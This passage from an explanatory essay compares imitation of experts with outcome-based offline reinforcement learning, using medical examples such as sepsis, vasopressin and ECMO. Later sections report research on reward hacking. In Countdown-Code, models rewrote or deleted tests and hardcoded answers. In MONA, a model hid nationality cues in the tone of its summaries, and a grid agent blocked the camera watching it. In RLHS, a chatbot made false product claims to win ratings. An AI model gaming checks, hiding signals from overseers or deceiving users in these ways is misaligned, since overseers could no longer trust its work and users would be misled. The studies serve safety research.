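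The team also tested conservative Q-learning on simulated robot arms rewarded only for success. The noisy logs in the last column came from an imperfect scripted controller and included failures, but they were the same size as the expert logs.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | Value learning, expert log | Value learning, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
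| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy logs worked best because they covered more situations and the rewards separated good actions from bad ones. A company that can safely collect imperfect attempts may do better with them than with the same number of clean demonstrations, but a hospital can't ask its doctors to make mistakes on purpose.

Results on human demonstrations were less impressive. On four tasks with a simulated hand, value learning did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same at handling a pen. Neither method succeeded at moving an object. These figures came after careful tuning, and without it value learning was worse on the first three tasks. In a large maze with expert data, value learning never reached the goal, while cloning reached it 4.8% of the time.

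Value learning can also fail on a very large log. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) used 1.4 million games of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game with about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, so no log can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Methods that learned $Q$ did worse than plain cloning, and some of the methods tested never won a game against the weakest opponent.

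The successful agents used a simpler method, which estimated how good each situation was if play continued the way humans usually played, and then improved on the human policy once. The best of these agents won 90% of games against an earlier clone. Such *one-step* methods avoid most of the invented values, but they can miss a stitched route. Suppose some people in the log also left A by an exit that always gives a reward of 0.6. Going to B is worth only 0.5 if the policy then continues as people usually did, so a one-step method takes the exit, while full value learning goes to B and gets 1.

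More recent systems for robots and language agents combine value estimates with imitation. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained one model to estimate how well a task was going, and used its estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. A separate robot policy called π*0.6 learned from both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input, and the company then ran it with the label set to "better". On some of its hardest tasks, this more than doubled the rate at which robots finished the work and roughly halved their failures. The gain did not come from old records alone, because the robots also made new attempts during training and people corrected them. For phone-operating agents, Hao Bai and colleagues developed Digi-Q in 2025. It learns to estimate the value of actions from a fixed log, then trains the agent to imitate the highest-valued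 of several actions the agent proposes.

### When the sickest patients get the strongest treatment

A log can contain every outcome and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the drug prevents a fifth of the deaths in every group:

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 50 | 4 (8%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
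| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 450 | 164 (36%) | 550 | 95 (17%) |

In the last row, the drug appears to double the risk of death. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome. Value learning will produce a policy of treating no one unless the log records how ill each patient was. With that record, it can compare patients who were equally ill, and the resulting policy will treat everyone.

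| Policy for these 1,000 patients | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 240 |
| The doctors' decisions | 259 |
| A clone that can't see severity and treats 45% at random | 273 |
| A value learner that can't see severity and treats no one | 300 |

In this example, a policy trained with outcomes does worse than one that copies the experts without them. The missing information also harms the copying policy, but that policy still treats some patients.

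The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is, for example if doctors withhold it from patients they consider beyond help.

Neither conservative nor implicit Q-learning solves this problem. The log contains hundreds of patients with and without the drug, so neither giving it nor withholding it looks rare. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field, Zhao (2026) likewise argues that these methods limit guesses about unfamiliar actions but can't recover a treatment effect that the data don't identify. Zhao adds that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that records only partly capture.

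Some of those reasons may be in the doctors' and nurses' notes. For *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ventilator policies on records from 10,125 intensive-care stays. Adding the notes as written brought no consistent improvement, partly because staff often copy old text into new notes. When the team separated new sentences from repeated ones, the policies' estimated value rose under all four evaluation methods. However, the reward was based on blood oxygen and ventilator settings rather than survival, and the team didn't test whether the notes had reduced confounding.

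### Judging a policy from old records

A hospital wants to know how well a new policy would work before using it on patients. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from patients whom doctors treated under the old policy. A common method gives patient $i$ the same kind of weight that can correct filtered cloning,

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is the doctors' policy. The new policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, $\sum_i w_i R_i / \sum_i w_i$.

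If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a patient whose doctor departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. A doctor who agrees with the policy 60% of the time will follow it through six decisions in a row for about 5% of patients. If the doctor agrees 30% of the time, that falls to 0.07%, or fewer than two patients out of 2,000.

The patients who remain can also have very unequal weights. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. If one patient out of 100 has a weight of 400 and the rest have a weight of 1, that patient has four-fifths of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.6.

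Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, show how serious this is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used records of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), with a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. Converting their average estimates to survival rates gives:

| Policy | Estimated survival | Effective number of patients |
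|---|---|---|
| The doctors' decisions | 86% | 2,297 |
| Always the doctors' most common treatment | 87% | 64 |
| Q-learning | 93% | 14 |
| Q-learning with a deep neural network | 95% | 1.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 84% | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 1.6 |

Random treatment got the highest estimate, which is absurd. The estimates for the learned policies are based on so few patients that they aren't much more trustworthy than the one for random treatment. Matsson and colleagues therefore recommend policies that stay close to what doctors commonly do, because existing records can at least be used to test them. However, such policies keep most of the errors that the majority of doctors share.

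A harmful policy can also score well for a more systematic reason. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the patients' weights would fall toward zero and most of the deaths would barely affect the average.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

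Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues brought offline reinforcement learning to wide attention in 2018 with the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system uses patients' records to group them into 750 states. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 treatments it estimates would reduce deaths the most.

With 750 states and 25 treatments, there are 18,750 combinations, so even a large log may contain only a few patients for some of them. A 2019 critique, summarized in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), warned that such small samples could lead to dangerous advice for the sickest patients. The usual treatments for these patients have reliably poor results because many of the patients die regardless of treatment, while a rare treatment can look better by luck. If the true survival rate is 40% and doctors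 have tried each of 20 rare treatments on three patients, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the treatments has no recorded deaths.

Another early policy, by Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues in 2017, recommended lower doses of vasopressors for severely ill patients than doctors gave. Confounding by indication would produce this pattern, although that doesn't prove the lower doses were wrong.

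In a reply to other critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) argues that the evaluation showed no sign of favoring the least sick patients. The reply also accepts that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the original estimates might be biased. When the system and the doctor disagree, the records provide little evidence about which was right. A successor system had the same problem with weights. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limits each patient's weight to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$, a range so wide that a single patient could still outweigh all the others.

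### OVISS and the evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy as a ladder with six rungs:

1. *Formulation:* do the situations, actions and rewards match the real clinical decision?
2. *Identification:* can the records support the comparison, given what they omit?
3. *Estimation:* does the policy appear to improve the average outcome?
4. *Stress testing:* does the result survive reasonable changes in the assumptions?
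5. *Prospective study:* does the policy help when clinicians use it?
6. *Monitoring:* does the benefit last after the hospital adopts it?

Most medical research of this kind stops before the fifth rung, including OVISS, the strongest recent sepsis study. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug for septic shock. They trained a model on 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin, and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

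The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Patients whose care matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital, after adjusting for recorded differences.

That study is large and its result is promising, but it is weaker on the second rung than on the third. The records omitted the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the result, which is that doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely. They calculate that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole result if it had an association of about 46% with both following the rule and the risk of death. Prompt antibiotics or surgery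 could plausibly have an effect that large.

The stress tests gave mixed results. When the team weighted later rewards slightly less ($\gamma = 0.95$ instead of 0.99), the reduction in the odds of death fell to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction also lost significance when the model made decisions every two hours, or when all parts of the reward counted equally. The team checked for spurious effects and found none, which is somewhat reassuring.

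Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, question the formulation too. The model lost 20 points for a death and gained one for a reduction in norepinephrine, so many small improvements could outweigh a death. They also think the apparent benefit is larger than earlier trials would suggest. In pooled randomized trials, the risk of death was 5% lower with vasopressin and similar drugs, with a margin of error from 13% lower to 4% higher. However, those trials didn't test the model's timing, and one gave weak evidence that vasopressin helps more in less severe shock.

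In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the best time to start vasopressin is still uncertain.

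*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial, VASSPR, that addresses part of the question. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two strategies for starting vasopressin. Nurses started it when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. Each hospital's starting strategy was random, so a doctor's private reasons couldn't determine the strategy assigned to a patient. Enrollment was due to end in July 2025.

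The trial compares two fixed thresholds, not the OVISS model, so it can support earlier vasopressin but can't show that the model chooses the right patients. It may also be too small to show whether earlier vasopressin reduces deaths. Its planners expected about 2,050 patients and an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 33.0% to 27.6%. If earlier vasopressin cut the odds of death by 19%, the rate would fall only to about 28.5%. If it cut the risk by 5%, as the earlier trials suggest, the rate would fall to about 31.4%, and a trial of this size would probably miss the difference.

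### Improving on clinicians where the log has enough cases

Two 2026 studies of children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, show the difference between cloning and cautious improvement. Both use records of 78 children, apparently the same ones. ECMO is rare in children, and trying new strategies on them would be unethical, so researchers have to work with small sets of existing records.

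Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, trained a model to imitate clinicians without using any reward. The records didn't list what clinicians had done, so the team inferred actions from hour-to-hour changes. Three of the four "actions" were changes in the patient's own readings, such as blood oxygen. If a child's lungs improved without any intervention, the method could record the improvement as a clinician's action.

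The later study, *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), switched to four settings that clinicians control directly, such as the ECMO machine's blood flow, and added a reward for stable vital signs and for avoiding brain injury. Its method sorts the hours of treatment into 100 groups of similar situations and treats an action as supported in a group if clinicians took it at least five times there. Unsupported actions keep the probability the clinicians gave them, and the rest goes to the supported action with the highest estimated value.

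Suppose clinicians in one group left the blood flow alone 92 times, raised it six times and lowered it twice. Lowering it has too little support, so the new policy still lowers it 2% of the time. If raising it has the highest estimated value, the new policy will raise it the other 98% of the time. The method can therefore overturn a habit that nearly all the clinicians share, which cloning can't do, but it may do so based on six hours of treatment, possibly all from one child.

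| Policy | Estimated value | Differs from the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −4.32 | 6% of the time |
| Improvement with at least 15 supporting cases | −3.56 | 9% |
| Improvement with at least 5 supporting cases | −3.04 | 20% |
| Value learning without limits | −0.18 | 68% |

The limit clearly controls how far the policy moves from the clinicians' choices, but whether moving further would help the children is less clear. The estimated values come from a second model trained by Bellman updates on the same kind of records, so that model can also overrate unfamiliar actions. The policy with five supporting cases had the best combined score, but the team designed that score to favor policies close to the clinicians' choices.

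How the team shortened the records could also affect the results. The team kept only the first 48 hours for children whose brain scores stayed normal, but followed those with persistent or worsening injury until their last assessment. A child with a long, worsening illness can therefore contribute many more hours of data than one who did well, and have more influence over which actions count as supported.

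## Does training on outcomes bring faults of its own?

Training on outcomes can correct errors that most experts share, but some researchers would leave outcomes out even when a log contains them. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and the recorded outcome may only be a proxy for the one that matters. A system that learns from long-term results may also find ways to achieve them that no expert can judge.

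### Good decisions that end badly

Suppose 1 in 200 patients with the same test results as the man with chest pain has a heart attack within a month, and admitting them all would do more harm than good. Discharging them is then the right decision, but a hospital that discharges 1,000 of them will record about five heart attacks. A model that learns from those five cases to admit such patients has learned the wrong decision from chance outcomes, because the five files look just like the other 995.

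A single outcome is weak evidence about a decision. In the infection example, the better drug cures 80% of patients and the worse one 60%. Seeing one patient recover on drug A raises the probability that A is the better drug from 50% to only 57%. People tend to give one case more weight than that. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision more highly when they heard it had turned out well.

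Value learning removes most of the effect of luck because it estimates each action's average result over many cases. Some popular methods don't average results this way. For example, a *Decision Transformer* learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, engineers specify a high reward, and the model takes the kind of action that usually preceded high rewards.

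Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong in a game with three choices. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a losing gamble that never pays exactly 1. The log contains each choice equally often, so among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and one-third gambled and got lucky. A model asked for a reward of 1 reproduces those proportions and earns

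$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, although it could have had 1 every time. A larger log doesn't help, because lucky gambles still make up a third of the episodes that paid 1.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups and replaces each trajectory's reward with its group's average. One network assigns the groups while another tries to predict what the environment will do next. Training penalizes any grouping that helps the second network, because such a grouping must contain information about luck. Lucky and unlucky gambles therefore end up in the same group, with a poor average. In the three games below, the best possible average score is 1:

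| Game | Asking for a high reward | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a sliding-tile puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Filtering by a yes-or-no result is safer. As with the database moves, an exact filtered clone never has a lower success rate than the experts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this for tasks with many steps, even when luck decided many of the successes. It also shows that the size of the improvement is closely tied to how far the new policy moves from the old one. A developer can therefore detect a filter that achieved little by comparing the two policies, without running new trials.

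The danger returns when a developer keeps only the records with the top scores on a graded result. Suppose a log has equal numbers of two kinds of trade. A cautious trade always earns $5. A risky one earns $20 one time in ten and loses $10 otherwise, so it loses $7 on average. If the developer keeps only trades that earned more than $10, all of them will be risky. A clone trained on them passes the $10 mark twice as often as the traders did, as Russo's theorem implies, but it loses an average of $7 per trade, while the traders lost $1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same problem in policies that aim for a high reward, which favor actions with the best upper range of results over those with the best average.

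### When the score is a stand-in

If a hospital rewards a model for every patient alive after 30 days, the model gets full reward for a treatment that delays death until day 31. Training on a substitute for the outcome that matters usually works at first, but the results get worse as the model optimizes harder for the substitute.

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. On average, half of an answer's lead over the average score is then error, so a 2-point lead overstates its quality by 1 point and a 6-point lead overstates it by 3. Quality still rises with the score in this example, but it can fall when the model learns to give answers that score well because of a fault in the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that high scores go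 with real quality early in training, but no longer do once the model produces answers unlike those the scoring was built for.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. Its training reward held near 0.50 while its accuracy on new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Lists of criteria, like those Mercor's professionals write, have the same weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that scores on such lists kept climbing after real quality had leveled off or begun to fall. Some of the models that got worse still scored almost as well as before on a general test graded by another language model, possibly because the same behavior also earned points from that grader.

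The clearest recent experiment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), connects reward hacking to cloning. It asked models to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Each puzzle came as two files, one for the solution and one with a program that tests it, and the model could edit both. It could pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The team could check the arithmetic separately, so it always knew which had happened.

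The experiment had three steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 16,000 puzzles, and the team kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without anyone asking for them.
2. The team trained smaller models to copy the solutions.
3. It then trained them by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, with a reward for passing the test.

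After copying, the models almost never cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, nearly always by removing the check, and it got worse at solving puzzles honestly as the cheating increased. Copying had introduced cheating as a rare behavior, and reinforcement learning made it common. When the team skipped copying and used only reinforcement learning, six of eight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, got better at the real task and didn't learn to cheat.

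The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model flagged as cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. This time, Qwen2.5-7B cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the copying stage, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any condition. A penalty for tampering also worked well. Strict instructions not to touch the test stopped the cheating, but the model's honest success rate fell to zero.

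All the models were small, and one of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat. A developer could prevent this particular cheat by making the test file read-only. But developers commonly use the filter from the first step, and it accepted every cheat because it checked only whether the test passed. Finding the cheats required a better outcome label, which few tasks have.

### Strategies that experts can't judge

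In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. "Move 37" is the best-known example of what training on outcomes can find and copying experts probably would not. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a stand-in for the real goal, a strange strategy that scores well could be brilliant or just exploiting the scoring, and people who don't understand the strategy can't tell which. A model trained to copy experts drifts into unfamiliar situations by mistake, but nothing in its training encourages it to seek them out.

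In *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought therefore argued for supervising the process instead of the outcome. A supervisor approves a system's steps if they make sense in advance. They pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

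They give two main arguments for process supervision. It can be used where outcome data are expensive or impossible to get, as with the effects of a policy over 30 years, and it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. Their example is a system that advises a business on hiring and product launches. Training on outcomes would teach it whichever decisions led to high returns, while training on process would teach it to imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a human supervisor who had AI tools to examine them thoroughly.

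They also explain why outcome training tends to win anyway. A developer can nearly always improve a metric by optimizing the whole system for it, even if no one can then understand the individual parts.

Rewarding each step isn't enough to prevent this. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on judgments of individual steps was more reliable in mathematics, though it was unclear how far this result would extend to other subjects. But if training adds up the rewards for all the steps, a model can still learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get.

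### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the action with the highest total of immediate and later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead prefers the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long plans, but only because each step looked sensible to the overseer.

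The team at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three settings, chosen to make reward hacking possible.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards, except that with MONA, the reward for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests.

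In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The team had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's summaries never mentioned nationality but described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model's decisions depended on that difference in tone. Under MONA, changing the nationality had no effect.

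The third was a simple grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in a version with a neural network, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training. After MONA training with an ideal overseer, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With an overseer trained from examples, the best version still never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may have needed more training.

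Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. They also acknowledge that it gives up strategies like Move 37, because an overseer who thinks a move is a blunder won't approve it. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking.

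The approval also has to be independent of results. In the loan task, the team tried basing the approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The hidden signals about nationality came back, because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy.

### What the overseers don't know

Training a policy on approval from people who never saw outcomes preserves the errors they share. In world 2 of the infection example, the doctors wrongly believe that drug A is better, so they would approve of it every time. A policy trained on their approval would do slightly worse than the clone, because the clone copies their occasional use of B.

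Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert, but only if the approval equals the results that would follow if the expert took over after the action. With such approval, the policy in world 2 would choose B and cure 80%. The doctors can't give it because they have never counted cures. The theorem therefore assumes knowledge that a log without outcomes doesn't contain.

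The two positions can be partly reconciled. MONA rules out basing approval on the results of the system's own actions, but overseers can still study what happened to earlier patients. A hospital could look up 100 patients treated with each drug, show the doctors the cure rates, and then ask them to judge the model's proposals. Training couldn't reward the model for manipulating those results, because they predate its actions. This would correct the shared error without directly rewarding the model for outcomes. It wouldn't help with the 30-year questions that concern Stuhlmüller and Byun, because nobody has those results yet.

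### Ratings given in hindsight

Another option is to collect approval after the rater knows the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer who needs an 8K television may be delighted when the chatbot falsely says a cheap model has that resolution, and discover the truth only after buying it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation learns to make such claims. In one training run, satisfaction rose steadily while real benefit to customers fell below zero.

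The team's alternative simulates what happens after the purchase and shows this to the rater first. During training, a large language model played both the customer and the rater. The team then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who gave one rating right after their decision and another after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
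|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Farquhar and colleagues criticize this approach because approval that depends on results can bring back hacks that take several steps, as in their loan experiment. The risk depends on what the system can influence. The shopping chatbot could affect which television the customer bought, but not that television's resolution. In the loan task, the model's summary directly influenced the decision that determined its approval. Many real jobs are closer to the loan task, because an adviser who stays involved can affect both the result and how it looks.

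Hindsight ratings also reintroduce the effect of luck. A rater who learns that a discharged patient had a heart attack will probably rate the doctor lower, even if the discharge was sensible. Showing raters the results of many similar cases would reduce this effect. A simulation can correct an error that the experts share only if its builders knew better than the experts did.

### How far to move from the experts

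A compromise is to train on outcomes but charge a price for departing from what experts do. Weisenthal writes it as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \lambda\, d(\pi, \hat\pi),$$

where $U$ is the patient's utility, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that imitates the clinicians, $d$ measures the distance between the two policies, and $\lambda$ sets the price. When $\lambda$ is zero, only utility counts, and when it is very large, the result is a clone. Chatbot developers use much the same formula, with users' ratings in place of patients' utility.

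Suppose the usual action is worth 0.70 and an unusual one, at a distance of 0.2, has an estimated value of 0.75:

| | Usual action | Unusual action |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Distance from expert practice | 0 | 0.2 |
| Score with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Score with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The unusual action has the better score only with the lower of the two $\lambda$ values. The choice switches at $\lambda = 0.25$, the gain of 0.05 divided by the distance of 0.2.

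Whether 0.25 is cautious or reckless depends on how much evidence supports the estimate of 0.75. If utility is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and the estimate comes from 25 patients, its standard error is about 0.09, and the unusual action has roughly a 28% chance of being worse than the usual one. With 2,500 patients, the standard error is 0.009 and that chance is negligible. The penalty should therefore fall as evidence accumulates, like the one in conservative Q-learning.

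However, more patients won't fix a flawed reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how much a model loses when it optimizes a stand-in under a distance penalty, and explains why optimizing the stand-in harder often leads to severe reward hacking. If the 0.75 measures survival to day 30 and the treatment only delays death, a high $\lambda$ offers useful protection even with 2,500 patients.

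Distance is also a crude measure of danger. Farquhar and colleagues object that it has no direct connection to how harmful or hard to supervise an action is. Moving a decimal point in a prescription barely changes the text but can kill the patient, while replacing an old drug with a safer one can count as a large change.

Weisenthal accepts that $\lambda$ is difficult to choose and suggests that clinicians already set it implicitly. In this account, a clinician sets $\lambda$ to zero by advising against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe, because the patient wants above all to avoid side effects. But that example mostly concerns $U$, since a patient who dreads side effects gets less from the drug. Patients should decide how much side effects matter to them. The penalty for departing from normal practice is a separate question that concerns how far to trust the estimates.

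Engineers shouldn't choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ by maximizing estimated utility. The penalty can only move the policy away from what the estimates favor, so this method would always select zero, even though the estimates may be inaccurate.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) suggest asking people how often they would tolerate a specified harm, which is an easier question to answer. They then use records from a policy already known to be safe to determine how far a new policy may depart from it. Suppose the safe policy causes the harm in 2% of cases and the hospital will tolerate 5%. If the new policy makes no action more than 2.5 times as likely as the safe policy does, its rate of harm can't exceed 5%. The new policy can often depart further if the data show that it avoids the harmful actions.

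The method tests increasingly bold policies and keeps the last one that passes before any fails. Choosing the boldest of all the policies that looked safe would favor those whose harm was underestimated by chance. Once the team adjusts for the limited number of records, it can guarantee, under certain technical conditions, that the average rate of harm stays within the limit.

A hospital would have trouble meeting two of this method's requirements. It must have recorded the harm in the safe policy's cases, so this method needs outcome labels too. It must also know how likely the safe policy was to take each action. Those probabilities are available for a computer program, but for doctors the hospital would have to estimate them from a log that may omit some of their reasons. The people who would suffer the harm should have a say in the limit, because the calculation can enforce a 5% limit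 but can't establish that 5% is acceptable.
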